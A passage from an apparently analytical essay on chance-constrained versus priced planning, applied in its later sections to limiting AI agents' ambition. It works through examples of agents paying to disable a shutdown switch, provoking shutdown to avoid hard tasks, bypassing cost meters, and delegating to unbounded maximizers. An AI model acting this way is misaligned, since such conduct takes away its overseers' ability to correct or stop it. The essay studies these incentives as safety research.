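| 1 | $2.01 | 0.87 | $7.50 | $2.30 | 0.90 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $2.64 | 0.73 | $7.50 | $4.61 | 0.90 | $20 |

The planned floor leads to the same price in both cases, while the chance of success can differ between them. If the prices differed, the agent could keep the same overall chance at a lower cost by spending a little less in the case with the higher price and a little more in the other. The re-imposed floor instead fixes the chance of success in each case and lets the price vary, much as a floor does across unrelated tasks. The disguise argument is therefore right that, within a single task, an agent with a planned floor behaves like a maximizer with one fixed price once it has made its plan.

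### Why a floor breaks step-by-step optimization

Planners usually solve long tasks with dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. The method depends on Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) describes this as the idea that the best policy solves the problem at every state the agent can reach, as well as at the first one.

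If an agent minimizes expected cost, its plan must continue in the cheapest way after a failure, because otherwise the agent could substitute a cheaper remainder and lower the plan's average cost. Under a success floor, the same substitution can make the plan miss the floor. After a failure in the two-stage task, the cheapest remainder is to spend nothing, but this lowers the overall chance of success to 0.50. How little the agent may spend there depends on how often it succeeds in other branches, so it can't plan one branch without knowing the others. Palmer and Vladimirsky, in *Optimal Stopping with a Probabilistic Constraint*, attribute this difficulty to the constraint's limiting a probability over an aggregate of trials.

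A fixed multiplier removes the dependence. The priced value of the two-stage plan is

λ·S − C = (½λ − 1) + ½·[λ·(1 − e^(−x)) − x].

The square bracket contains only what happens after the failure. The agent does best by making the bracket as large as possible, whatever the first term is, and it can do that without knowing how it reached the failure. With more branches, each has its own bracket, weighted by the branch's probability, and dynamic programming works again.

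Palmer and Vladimirsky carry this out for a process that wanders at random over a network. The agent pays a fee k for every step it lets the process continue and a fee that depends on the position when it stops. It minimizes the average total, subject to a cap ε on the probability that the total exceeds a limit. If some policy keeps that probability strictly below ε, there is a multiplier λ with which each decision becomes a comparison of two numbers:

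- the cost of stopping now, plus λ if stopping now would take the total over the limit;
- the cost of one more step, plus the average value of the positions the process may reach next.

The agent takes the smaller. While the total is still under the limit, the price makes the agent stop at some positions where it would otherwise have continued, to lock in a total below the limit. Later, at some positions where stopping would break the limit, the price makes it continue where it would otherwise have stopped, because it may still reach a target where stopping is free. When the two numbers are equal, the agent may have to randomize, but, like the robot with two doors, it needs to do so for at most one combination of position and time.

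The agent has to keep the multiplier it started with. Chong and colleagues prove that the same multiplier satisfies Bellman's equation at every state the best policy can reach. They also show that the policy may not be optimal for the original constraint at those states, because it may no longer satisfy the constraint there. In the two-stage task, spending $1.61 after a failure is best at a price of $5 but gives only a 0.80 chance of success. An agent that recalculated its multiplier at that point to meet a floor of 0.90 would get $10.

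### Carrying the floor forward

The agent can also keep a floor and update it. In the two-stage task, the plan gives certain success in half of the cases and a 0.80 chance in the other half, for an average of 0.90. If the agent remembers after a failure that its remaining floor is 0.80, it will again choose to spend $1.61. Chong and colleagues call the amount by which the constraint changes "residual slackness", and they show that the original policy is still optimal under the adjusted constraint.

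Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, build a replanning rule on the same fact. They study controllers that recompute their plan at every step, such as one steering a vehicle that must finish a trip without a collision. They prove that the remaining chance of success stays constant on average, counting missions that have already failed as zero, though in any one mission it may fall well below the target. Each new plan must therefore be at least as likely to succeed from the current state as the old plan. They also allow a looser rule, in which each new plan keeps only an agreed fraction of the old plan's chance, such as 99.9%. The guarantee for the whole mission is then the original one multiplied by all of these fractions.

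Their rule has the practical advantage that the agent can always obey it, if necessary by keeping the old plan. If the floor is re-imposed instead, bad luck can leave the agent with no plan that reaches 0.90.

They warn against a third way of applying a floor, requiring a minimum chance of success at each step. To guarantee a 0.90 chance over a 100-step mission without knowing how failures at different steps are related, the controller must require 0.999 at each step. Failures often occur together in the same few missions, so the real chance of finishing safely may be far higher than 0.90, and the controller then incurs more cost than the floor requires.

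Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, trace the whole difficulty to the information on which an agent bases its decisions. They call a sequence of problems dynamically consistent if the strategy that was best at the start is still best for every later problem. An agent's current state normally tells it all it needs to know, but a constraint on probability changes this because it concerns all the states the agent might have been in. Consistency returns if the agent bases each decision on both its current state and the probability distribution over states that its plan had implied. They describe the resulting equation as conceptual, since a probability distribution is too large to compute with.

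In many tasks, adding a few numbers to the state is enough. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) does this to turn a requirement on the whole trajectory into a requirement on an expected sum, which dynamic programming can handle. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds one variable that stores the relevant history and another that corrects for the discounting of later costs. But each extra variable adds computation, and Palmer and Vladimirsky report that Pfeiffer compared this approach with using a multiplier and found the multiplier more efficient.

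### Whether the plan should survive the news

Carpentier and colleagues call it a "naive" modelling choice to keep the constraint at the same level in every later problem, as a re-imposed floor does. They consider it questionable because the perception of the constraint may change over time. Others think the planned constraint is the questionable one, and they have good examples.

The best-known example is due to Haviv (1996), and Chong and colleagues retell it. A process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half the time, it enters a part of the system where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. The other half of the time, it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between an option that earns $10 a step and one that earns $20 a step but puts the process in bad states 10% of the time. Taking the $20 option would bring the average over both halves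 to 15%, which exceeds the cap, so the agent has to take the $10. Yet an agent that started at y with the same cap would take the $20, since 10% is under 12.5%. The two agents face the same future, but the first earns half as much because its cap also counts the branch it didn't enter.

A planned constraint can also be too loose. In an example that Chong and colleagues call "squander or save", a person wants to limit her chance of going broke before she retires, and she has a very small chance of winning the lottery. The most enjoyable plan that keeps her average risk under the cap is to save if she loses and squander everything if she wins. Squandering is still risky after a win, but winning is so rare that the added risk hardly affects the average.

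*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave. The rover can go through tunnel A, which earns more, or tunnel B. Rocks in a tunnel cause 10 units of wheel damage, and the expected damage must stay at or below 5. At first there is an even chance of rocks in A. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage in A is 8 after a reading of "rocks" and 2 after a reading of "no rocks". These average to 5, so a constraint applied only at planning time allows the rover to enter A after either reading. The rover then enters A even when rocks are likely there, although B would have kept the expected damage within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

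Replanning halfway can earn less than following either plan from the start. In the simplified model, committing to A earns 12 on average and choosing B at the outset earns 10. A rover that starts toward A, replans under a new limit of 5, and switches to B after a bad reading earns less than 10.

They propose that the agent plan from the start knowing that the limit will apply after every reading. At each point, the damage so far plus the expected future damage must stay within the original limit. For a success floor, this means that the floor is re-imposed after every reading and the agent foresees this. Bellman's principle then holds again. In their tests, these policies earned rewards competitive with those of the planned constraint, without the self-destruction.

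They also prove that such an agent never needs a lottery. The lottery between the post and the better courier gave a 0.90 chance of on-time delivery for $8.35, but if the draw selects the post, the sender knows that her chance is now 0.50. The outcome of the draw is new information, and if the floor applies again at that point, she can't use the post. She has to pay $9 for the cheap courier, which maximizing at a price never selects. Lotteries therefore close the duality gap only for planned floors.

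The coin in the independence test works the same way. With a floor of 0.92 and an even chance that the task gets done for free, the agent preferred the plan that costs $1 and succeeds with probability 0.90. If the coin lands and the task is not free, the agent keeps the $1 plan under a planned floor. Under a re-imposed floor, it switches to the $3 plan, which succeeds with probability 0.95. So once the coin lands, an agent that violates independence must either change its mind or stick to a plan it would not choose if it started now. The priced agent does neither, because it ranks the two plans the same way before and after the toss.

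Haviv's own remedy was to require that the limit hold in every run, with probability one. Chong and colleagues point out that no policy can satisfy this in his example, because in half of cases the process spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. They suggest imposing the constraint only where the agent's decisions have some influence, which lets the agent take the $20 at y. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead updates an allowance called "risk-to-go", and reports that this also resolves the example.

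Consistency alone is weak evidence for any of these choices. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs measures of risk, state by state, under which that policy is time consistent. A planner who likes a policy can often find a standard that it meets at every stage. Whether the rover should enter the rocky tunnel depends on who bears the damage, as it did with the sender's lottery. The planned constraint suits the owner of a thousand rovers, but not someone who has promised never to take her only rover into a tunnel with an expected damage above 5.

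### Blau's dilemma

The choice between the two floors also determines whether free information can do harm. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which it does, using the basic chance-constrained model. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of learning the facts exactly, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of imperfect evidence about them, such as a test result. In Blau's example both were negative and perfect information was worse, a result he summarized as 0 > EVSI > EVPI.

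The same order appears in a small invented example. A task is easy with probability 0.9, and $1 is then enough to succeed. Otherwise the task is hard, and success takes $10. The agent has a success floor of 0.90 and doesn't know which kind of task it has. It spends $1 and succeeds exactly 90% of the time.

Now someone tells the agent, for free, whether the task is easy or hard, and the floor applies again after the agent finds out. If the task is easy, the agent spends $1. If it is hard, spending $1 has no chance of success, so the agent has to spend $10. Its average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = $1.90. The information raises its average cost by 90 cents, so it would pay up to that amount not to be told.

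Under a planned floor, the agent spends $1 on easy tasks and nothing on hard ones. It still succeeds 90% of the time, at an average cost of 90 cents, so the information is worth 10 cents. A priced agent that values success at $5 behaves the same way. Without information it spends $1 and scores 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.50. With information it scores 4 on easy tasks and 0 on hard ones, where success would cost more than $5, for an average of 3.60.

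Imperfect information is an intermediate case. Suppose an alarm goes off for half of the hard tasks and never for an easy one. When it is silent, the chance that the task is easy rises to about 0.947, so spending $1 still meets the floor if it is imposed again after the signal.

| What the agent learns | Re-imposed floor: average cost | Value of the information | Planned floor: average cost | Value of the information | Price of $5: average score | Value of the information |
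|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | | $1.00 | | 3.50 | |
| Alarm for half of the hard tasks | $1.45 | −0.45 | $0.95 | +0.05 | 3.55 | +0.05 |
| Whether the task is hard | $1.90 | −0.90 | $0.90 | +0.10 | 3.60 | +0.10 |

The re-imposed column has Blau's order, 0 > −0.45 > −0.90. In the other columns better information is worth more, as one would expect.

Free information can never have a negative value under a planned floor, whatever the numbers in the example. Suppose π is the cheapest plan that meets the floor without the news. After the news, the agent can still carry out π. Its success rate and average cost are unchanged, so it still meets the planned floor. The information only adds to the available plans, so the cheapest one that meets the floor can't cost more than π.

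The same argument covers the priced agent, and it takes one line. If a is an action and V(a, b) is its priced value when the news is b, then

max over a of Σ P(b)·V(a, b) ≤ Σ P(b)·[max over a of V(a, b)].

The left side is the best the agent can do when it must take the same action whatever the news, and the right side is the best it can do when it may choose an action for each piece of news.

The argument fails for a re-imposed floor because the agent may no longer ignore the news. "Always spend $1" was an allowed plan until the agent learned that the task was hard. The news makes new plans possible but also rules some out, and in this example it rules out the cheapest one. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same distinction for an agent that has no single probability distribution and judges each option by its lowest expected value. Free information can't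 harm that agent if it may keep to a policy that ignores the signal, but can harm it if it has to act on the signal. The paper also credits Wakker with showing how violations of independence can make an agent averse to information.

One defense of the re-imposed floor is that the 90 cents raised the success rate from 0.9 to 1. A priced agent with a price of $20 makes the same payments as the agent with the re-imposed floor, $1 in both kinds of case before the news and $1 or $10 after it. At that price the extra 0.1 of success is worth $2, so the information brings a net gain of $1.10. The 90 cents would break even at a price of $9. But a floor assigns no value to success above it, so the designer of an agent that follows one has to name a price before saying that the information was worth having.

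### The replies to Blau

Blau called his dilemma "apparent" and suggested a resolution. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, separated it into two parts, that perfect information is worth less than sample information and that both have negative value. They described it as something Blau believed he had found. They complained that he moved from it to philosophical objections about Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics, and only sketched how those objections were connected to chance constraints.

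Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, considered a planner who knows the general form of an uncertain quantity's distribution but is missing one of its parameters, and who can observe a sample before deciding. For models in which the planner pays to repair a shortfall, Jagannathan used Bayesian methods to derive the value of the sample and the net gain from collecting it. He then used a utility function to obtain similar results for chance-constrained models.

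LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, accepted that information behaves normally in the problem Jagannathan had solved, but denied that it was the right problem. He argued that introducing a utility function produces a Bayesian maximization that is not equivalent to the chance-constrained problem, so information's normal behaviour there doesn't refute examples such as Blau's.

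The invented task supports his claim. Before the news, the agent with the re-imposed floor and the agent with a price of $5 both spend $1, so they look equivalent. After the news, the agent with the floor pays $10 for a hard task, while the agent with the price gives up. The +0.10 is correct for the agent with the price, and the −0.90 is still correct for the agent with the floor.

Jagannathan's *Response*, published the same year, contested a narrower point. LaValle had claimed that the utility function U(z, F₁, …, Fₙ) had to be linear in F₁, and that the results on chance constraints were therefore invalid. Jagannathan offered a counterexample to show that this claim rested on an erroneously stated result. If F₁ is the probability of meeting a constraint, as seems natural in such a model, then a utility linear in F₁ puts an ordinary price on success, while a nonlinear one could do something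 more unusual, such as price the logarithm of the probability. Allowing nonlinear utilities would widen the choice of objectives that a chance-constrained problem could be matched to, but it wouldn't by itself restore a hard floor, which has a jump at 0.90.

In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau (1987) reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. Blau's anomaly therefore remains for the model he described. This fits the arithmetic above, where explaining the 90 cents requires a price that the floor doesn't provide.

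Replacing the constraint with a utility function resolves the dilemma but removes the floor. An agent that values success at $5 will succeed less often when more of its tasks are hard, with no minimum success rate. A planned floor also resolves the dilemma, and the agent still succeeds 90% of the time on average, but no particular task is guaranteed a 0.90 chance once the agent learns more about it. A client whose task turns out to be hard gets no attempt at all, and the average is met through other clients' tasks. If she is entitled to a 0.90 chance whatever the agent learns, the agent has to pay $10 for her task, and the negative value of information follows from that entitlement.

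## What the equivalence means for limiting the ambition of AI agents

People who want AI agents with limited ambitions mostly care about how much the agents spend, whether they resist being switched off, and what they damage along the way. Success floors and prices lead to different behavior on the first two points. They share most of their faults on the third, because both depend on the same measure of cost.

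### What a limit buys

An agent that counts only success keeps escalating its effort, but a finite price on success limits how much it will spend. If the agent can do nothing at zero cost, its best plan has λ·S − C of at least zero, where S is the probability of success and C is the expected cost, so C ≤ λ·S ≤ λ. An agent with a price of $20 therefore never plans to spend more than $20 on average, however hard the task is.

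A floor agent won't spend more to raise its chance of success above the floor, but there is no cap on what it will spend to reach the floor. In the exponential example, reaching a floor of 0.95 costs about $3 at k = 1 and about $3,000 at k = 0.001.

Most people who ask for an agent that does just enough have something else in mind. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described it in *Defining a limited satisficer*. The agent makes the least effort that reaches its goal, and if it can't reach the goal without upsetting the outside world, it accepts failure. A success floor produces only the first behavior. To get the second, a designer has to add a cost ceiling, such as "succeed with probability 0.95 if that costs at most $10, and otherwise stop and report". The agent is then meant to miss its floor on hard tasks.

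### Paying to stay switched on

A spending limit matters most when something threatens the whole task at once. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that prefers to keep its options open, and that can model its overseers, would see the people who can close those options as something to manage. It notes that researchers have measured this preference only in small simulated worlds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering training. Controls that restrict a system's autonomy rule out some high-performing courses of action, so strong optimization favours resisting the controls.

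The exponential example shows how large the incentive is. Take k = 1 and suppose there is a 3% chance that the operators switch the agent off, which makes the task fail. The agent commits its spending x in advance, so a shutdown doesn't reduce its cost. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.97·(1 − e^(−x)).

To reach a floor of 0.95, the agent needs e^(−x) ≤ 0.02/0.97, so it spends ln 48.5, or $3.882. Without the risk it would spend ln 20, or $2.996. It would therefore pay up to 89 cents to remove the risk, for example by disabling the switch.

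Without the risk, the agent with a price of $20 scores 16.004. With the risk, it maximizes 19.4·(1 − e^(−x)) − x, spends ln 19.4 and scores 15.435. It would therefore pay up to 57 cents to remove the risk. For any price λ well above 1, the same calculation gives a maximum payment of 0.03·λ − 0.03.

| Floor | Floor agent pays at most | Price that gives the same plan without the risk | Priced agent pays at most |
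|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $0.13 | $5 | $0.12 |
| 0.90 | $0.33 | $10 | $0.27 |
| 0.95 | $0.89 | $20 | $0.57 |
| 0.96 | $1.36 | $25 | $0.72 |
| 0.969 | $3.40 | $32.26 | $0.94 |
| 0.97 | any amount | $33.33 | $0.97 |
| 0.99 | any amount | $100 | $2.97 |

At low floors the two agents behave almost alike. At floors of 0.97 and above, no amount of spending on the task meets the floor while the switch works. Only plans that remove the risk meet it, and the agent has to take the cheapest of these, whatever it costs.

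In every task, the priced agent would pay only a finite amount to remove a shutdown risk. Suppose the chance of shutdown is r and the agent keeps the plan it would have used without the risk. Its chance of success falls by r·S, so its score falls by λ·r·S. Its best plan under the risk scores at least as well, so removing the risk is worth at most λ·r·S, which is no more than λ·r because S is at most 1. In this task, λ·r is 20 × 0.03, or 60 cents.

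The amount the agent would pay to stay switched on is finite, but it can be large. At a price of $1 million, the agent spends only $13.82 on the task but would pay almost $30,000 to keep itself switched on. The price grows with the floor, so a designer who converts a floor of 0.999999 into a price gets an agent like this. The comparison at 0.95 also depends on which price is treated as equivalent. With the switch working, the shadow price of the 0.95 floor is 1/(0.97 − 0.95), or $50. An agent with that price spends $3.882, the same as the floor agent, but it would pay up to $1.47 to remove the risk of being switched off. That is more than the floor agent would pay, because the agent with a price also values the extra success it would then buy.

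A floor limits an agent better than a price does when the agent can meet the floor without resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent's only method is a standard routine that succeeds 99 times in 100 if nobody interrupts it. With a 3% chance of shutdown, it succeeds with probability 0.960, which is above the floor of 0.95. The floor agent therefore pays nothing to disable the switch, while the agent with a price of $20 would still pay up to 59 cents. So the floor agent can be either the safer or the more dangerous of the two. A small change in the floor can move it from one to the other, and so can operators becoming more likely to use the switch.

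That second route gets worse if the success floor is re-imposed after every piece of news. Once an agent with a floor of 0.95 learns that the operators are more than 5% likely to stop it, no plan that leaves the switch alone is acceptable, so it resists hardest when people have begun to doubt it.

Armstrong's wish list rules this out by requiring that a limited agent with the goal u not effectively resist another agent trying to minimize u. A commenter on the post objected that an agent with a threshold "would use everything it has" to stop an opponent that made the threshold hard to reach. Armstrong agreed that this was the behaviour to avoid, and said he wanted a threshold that depends on how hard the goal is. A fixed price has that effect, since the agent accepts a lower chance of success when success costs more.

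### How to score a shutdown

The incentive comes from counting a shutdown as a failure, so the obvious repair is to count it as something else. Let w be the credit the agent gets for a shutdown, where a success gets 1 and a failure 0. If S is its chance of success when nobody shuts it down, a floor of 0.95 requires

0.03·w + 0.97·S ≥ 0.95.

| Credit for a shutdown, w | Required S | Spending | Attitude to the 3% risk |
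|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.979 | $3.88 | pays up to $0.89 to remove it |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | $3.00 | indifferent |
| 1 | 0.948 | $2.97 | pays up to $0.03 to keep it |

If shutdown earns full credit, the agent has a small reason to favor the switch even when it can't influence the operators. When it can influence them, getting shut down becomes the cheapest plan. If a ten-cent message is enough to make them switch it off, the agent sends the message, meets its success floor and leaves the task undone. The priced agent does the same, because a credited shutdown scores 20 − 0.10 = 19.90 and doing the task scores 16.00.

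The middle row, where the credit is exactly p, looks better. The condition becomes r·p + (1 − r)·S ≥ p, which reduces to S ≥ p for any r below 1. The floor is therefore conditional, requiring the agent to succeed with probability at least 0.95 when nobody shuts it down. The risk of shutdown no longer affects whether the agent meets the floor, so the agent has no direct incentive to disable the switch.

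Conditioning leaves several other incentives, the first of which comes from cost. So far the agent has committed its money in advance. If it pays as it goes, a shutdown before the work starts saves the whole $3. The average cost is then $2.91 at a 3% risk of shutdown and 0.3 cents at a 99.9% risk, and the agent still meets the conditional floor in the few runs that remain. An agent that can send the ten-cent message therefore sends it. To remove this incentive, the designer has to average both cost and success over only the runs without a shutdown.

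Even then, the agent can gain by choosing which runs count. Take the task that is easy and costs $1 nine times in ten, and is otherwise hard and costs $10. Suppose the agent can tell which kind it has. To succeed 95% of the time without influencing which runs count, it does every easy task and half of the hard ones, at an average cost of $1.40. If it can instead get itself switched off whenever the task is hard, for instance by behaving alarmingly, only the easy tasks count, and it succeeds at all of them for $1 each.

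A stricter version avoids this by having the agent compute its chance of success and its cost in a model where the switch doesn't work and everything else is unchanged. The chance of an easy task is then 0.9 whatever the agent does to provoke a shutdown, so the agent gains nothing by provoking one.

The agent's indifference to the switch still causes problems. The switch is useless in the model, so the agent has no reason to keep it working. If the cheapest route for a new cable cuts through the wire to the switch and saves a cent, the agent cuts the wire. If it builds a helper program, it has no reason to give the helper a switch. The actual chance of success is also below the floor, because the agent aims for 0.95 in the model but achieves only 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92. A user who wants a working switch has to accept this lower chance and also include the switch in the cost measure, so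 that damage to it counts against a plan.

### Harms outside the cost measure

An effect that C leaves out has a price of zero. Suppose a dirty method raises k from 1 to 1.1 but does $50 of damage to neighbours, which C doesn't include. Using it saves the floor agent 27 cents and raises the priced agent's score by 28 cents, so both use it. A comment on *Defining a limited satisficer* describes an agent asked for ten paperclips, which may find that making them and killing everyone takes hardly more effort than just making them, and then does whichever its search turns up first. If the agent minimizes cost, search order no longer decides between the two plans, but the agent is certain to choose the lethal one if it is even slightly cheaper.

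The best reply is that limited agents do less of everything, including harm. Heitzig, who leads a project on non-maximizing agents at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, makes this point about utility functions that omit side effects their designers didn't anticipate. He argues that an agent with a modest target exploits these omissions less, leaving people much better off than if it had maximized.

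A modest success floor limits harms that grow with effort. If the damage is the square of the spending, an agent with a floor of 0.95 does $9 of damage in the exponential example, and one with a price of a million dollars on success does $191. The floor doesn't limit a harm that comes with the cheapest method, such as the dirty method, which does $50 of damage at any floor above zero.

Arbital raises a second difficulty with cost. An AI that paints one car pink while minimizing its impact on everything else is still trying as hard as it can to push that impact towards zero, and Arbital expects it to find any flaw in the impact measure. Similarly, the floor agent no longer maximizes success, but it still searches all the plans that meet the floor for the one with the lowest C. If C is the electricity that a meter records, a plan that bypasses the meter has a C of zero, so the agent chooses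 it. Replacing the floor with a price doesn't help, because the priced agent subtracts the same C.

A second commenter on Armstrong's post described exactly the floor agent's problem, minimizing effort and harm to others subject to a threshold on the goal, and then suggested relaxing the minimization. Under the looser rule, the agent considers plans in an order that roughly increases in effort and harm, and takes the first one that is good enough. If the goal is to keep a room at the right brightness, adjusting the curtains comes early in the order, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the agent will almost certainly never reach it. The agent is less likely to exploit a flaw in the measure of effort and harm, because it doesn't look for the lowest score. But the rule depends entirely on the order, which someone has to write so that it covers plans nobody has thought of.

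### Handing the task to a maximizer

An agent can also satisfy its limits by delegating the work to an AI that has none. Suppose that for $1 the agent can start another AI that cares only about success and succeeds with probability 0.9999. Doing the task itself would cost the floor agent $3, so it delegates. The priced agent also delegates, because delegating scores 19.00, compared with 16.00 for doing the task itself.

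Whenever some plan meets the success floor, delegating to a capable enough maximizer of success will also meet it. Arbital calls the bare floor reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because an agent with no cost to minimize may build a maximizer as readily as another agent like itself. An agent that also minimizes cost must build the maximizer if that is the lowest-cost plan that meets the floor, and otherwise won't.

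The result then depends on whose spending C counts. If the maximizer would go on to use $10,000 worth of other people's resources, neither agent starts it when C includes those resources, but both do when C covers only the agent's own spending. Arbital proposes something close to the first rule, in which the optimizing power of anything the agent builds counts against the plan. It notes that the problem is hard to reproduce in present machine learning systems or to represent faithfully in a toy problem, and that the boundary of what counts as optimizing is unclear, because even an ordinary thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target.

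The two agents differ again when their own methods fall short of the floor. If those methods can reach only 0.94, the agent with a floor of 0.95 has to delegate at any cost, even if its cost measure is complete. The agent with a price of $20 won't delegate if that costs more than the extra success is worth at that price.

Quantilizers, proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor, handle delegation differently. A quantilizer starts from some ordinary distribution over plans, ranks the plans by expected utility, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. No plan can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. If one ordinary plan in a million involves building a maximizer, the quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Arbital considers this the key idea, since a quantilizer isn't indifferent between turning itself into a maximizer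 and not doing so. But if good long-run results are very unlikely under the ordinary distribution, the quantilizer may fall short of them.

### The case for dropping the objective

Floors, prices and quantilizers all rank plans by some function. Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction*, argue for doing without one. They doubt that any utility function would be safe to maximize, because people have never agreed on universal values and there may be no moral facts to agree on. Even if people agreed, someone would have to write the function in a form a machine can compute and verify that the machine follows it. As a working hypothesis, they propose that no advanced AI should be allowed to maximize any function of the state or history of the world.

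They define a maximizer as an agent whose decision procedure hands an objective function to an optimization algorithm and carries out the answer. The definition specifies the process to exclude the trivial sense in which every agent, like the rolling stone, is a maximizer. By that standard the floor agent is close to a maximizer, whether or not its preferences satisfy the independence axiom, because it optimizes over plans and its objective, expected cost, is a function of the history of the world.

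Alternatively, the designer can specify ranges that results should fall into. The SatisfIA project calls these ranges aspirations, and gives the example of a climate-managing system told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP. The agent also tries to keep cost within an acceptable range instead of minimizing it.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an algorithm for tasks with finitely many states, none of which the agent visits twice. The algorithm covers success floors as a special case. The user can require that each of several good events has a probability of at least α and each of several bad ones a probability of at most β.

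1. It works out which average results are still attainable from its current state and after each action.
2. It picks one candidate action freely, by any criterion, and others that could pull the average back in each direction.
3. It chooses at random among the candidates, with odds that bring the average into the required range and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
4. It remembers what the action was supposed to achieve and uses that as the range for the next step.

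In the document example, suppose the aspiration is exactly a 0.90 chance of arriving by noon. If the agent freely picks the ordinary post, it can reach 0.90 by mixing the post with the better courier in the same lottery as before. If it picks the cheap courier, which an agent maximizing at a price would never choose, whatever the price, it already has a 0.90 chance and needs no lottery. The fourth step resembles a planned floor that the agent carries forward, and it guarantees that the agent's average results fall within the user's range if that range is attainable at the start.

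The algorithm also narrows the range as it runs. An agent that starts with "at least 0.95" can later have an upper limit below the highest attainable value, and it is then not allowed to pursue the maximum, even if doing so adds no cost. SatisfIA presents this lack of a preference for more as the main difference from satisficing.

An upper limit on an average is weak protection by itself. An agent required to succeed with probability 0.95 can carry out an extreme plan that always works with probability 0.95 and otherwise do nothing. Protection therefore depends mainly on the second step, where Dima and colleagues use the agent's freedom to choose among actions to add safety criteria. One criterion measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its current state, if it malfunctioned or chose to. Another measures how far its behaviour departs from a default policy, perhaps learned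 from people. They advise against minimizing any of these, for the reason Arbital gives about impact, and instead make safer actions more likely. They also think that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents tend to seek power if changing a parameter, such as the goal, redirects their decisions, whether or not they are optimal. A forum post of the same name lists satisficers among the designs covered, along with quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. Suppose an agent can end in ten outcomes, is switched off in only one of them, and picks at random among those its goal makes acceptable. Averaged over all the ways of assigning goals to outcomes, it stays on nine times in ten,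 because nine of the ten outcomes leave it on.

The theorem averages over all possible goals, but nobody picks an agent's goal at random, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. The philosopher David Thorstad examines how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. An aspiration-based agent's safety criteria are meant to steer its choice away from uniform randomness, so the theorem is more of a warning against leaving those criteria out.

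Aspirations also have the floor agent's problem with shutdown, because the guarantee covers only attainable ranges. If the chance of shutdown is 3% and the required success probability is at least 0.97, the agent can again meet the requirement only by disabling the switch. If the requirement is 0.95 and the permitted cost runs up to $5, the agent can spend $3.90 and leave the switch alone, or disable it, and its safety criteria determine which it does. Generous ranges therefore matter as much here as slack did for the floor.

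Delegation is also unsolved, because the rule against maximizing would need a companion rule against causing others to maximize, which Jacobs and colleagues leave outside the project's scope for now. They also require the decision procedure to be written by hand, which rules out a single large neural network trained to act, the kind of model behind most current AI agents. An earlier attempt in the same project, *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, used learning and reported promising preliminary results on simple choice problems, but the project then switched to planning because of difficulties with the learning algorithms. The published experiments of Dima and colleagues measured how much computation the method needs on random test problems, but did not test whether the resulting behaviour is safer.

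### Maximizing human power softly

In Heitzig's later papers with Ram Potham, the agent has an objective again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives the AI the objective of preserving and increasing people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula for this objective from a list of axioms.

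For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability that a person would attain it, discounted for delay, without guessing what she wants. It applies an exponent greater than 1 to each estimate, which favours reliable options, then adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. This gives her power in bits, so someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has three bits. Adding up across people gives more weight to those with little power.

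The AI then chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of β times the action's value in bits. At β = 1, an action worth one more bit is twice as likely, and at β = 10 it is about a thousand times as likely. β is kept finite to limit the damage if the measure of power is wrong. The paper also mentions using the measure as a constraint, such as requiring that human power never fall below its starting level, but notes that this might leave no permitted action. The floor agent has the same problem with a 0.97 floor, and a soft price avoids it in both cases.

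In the 2026 paper's formal result about shutdown, one person has a pause button and a destroy button, and the AI can enable or disable each. Her power is y bits while the AI is running and a smaller x bits while it isn't. The AI assumes that whenever she can, she will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q. For most values of p, q, x and y, it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or y − x is too large.

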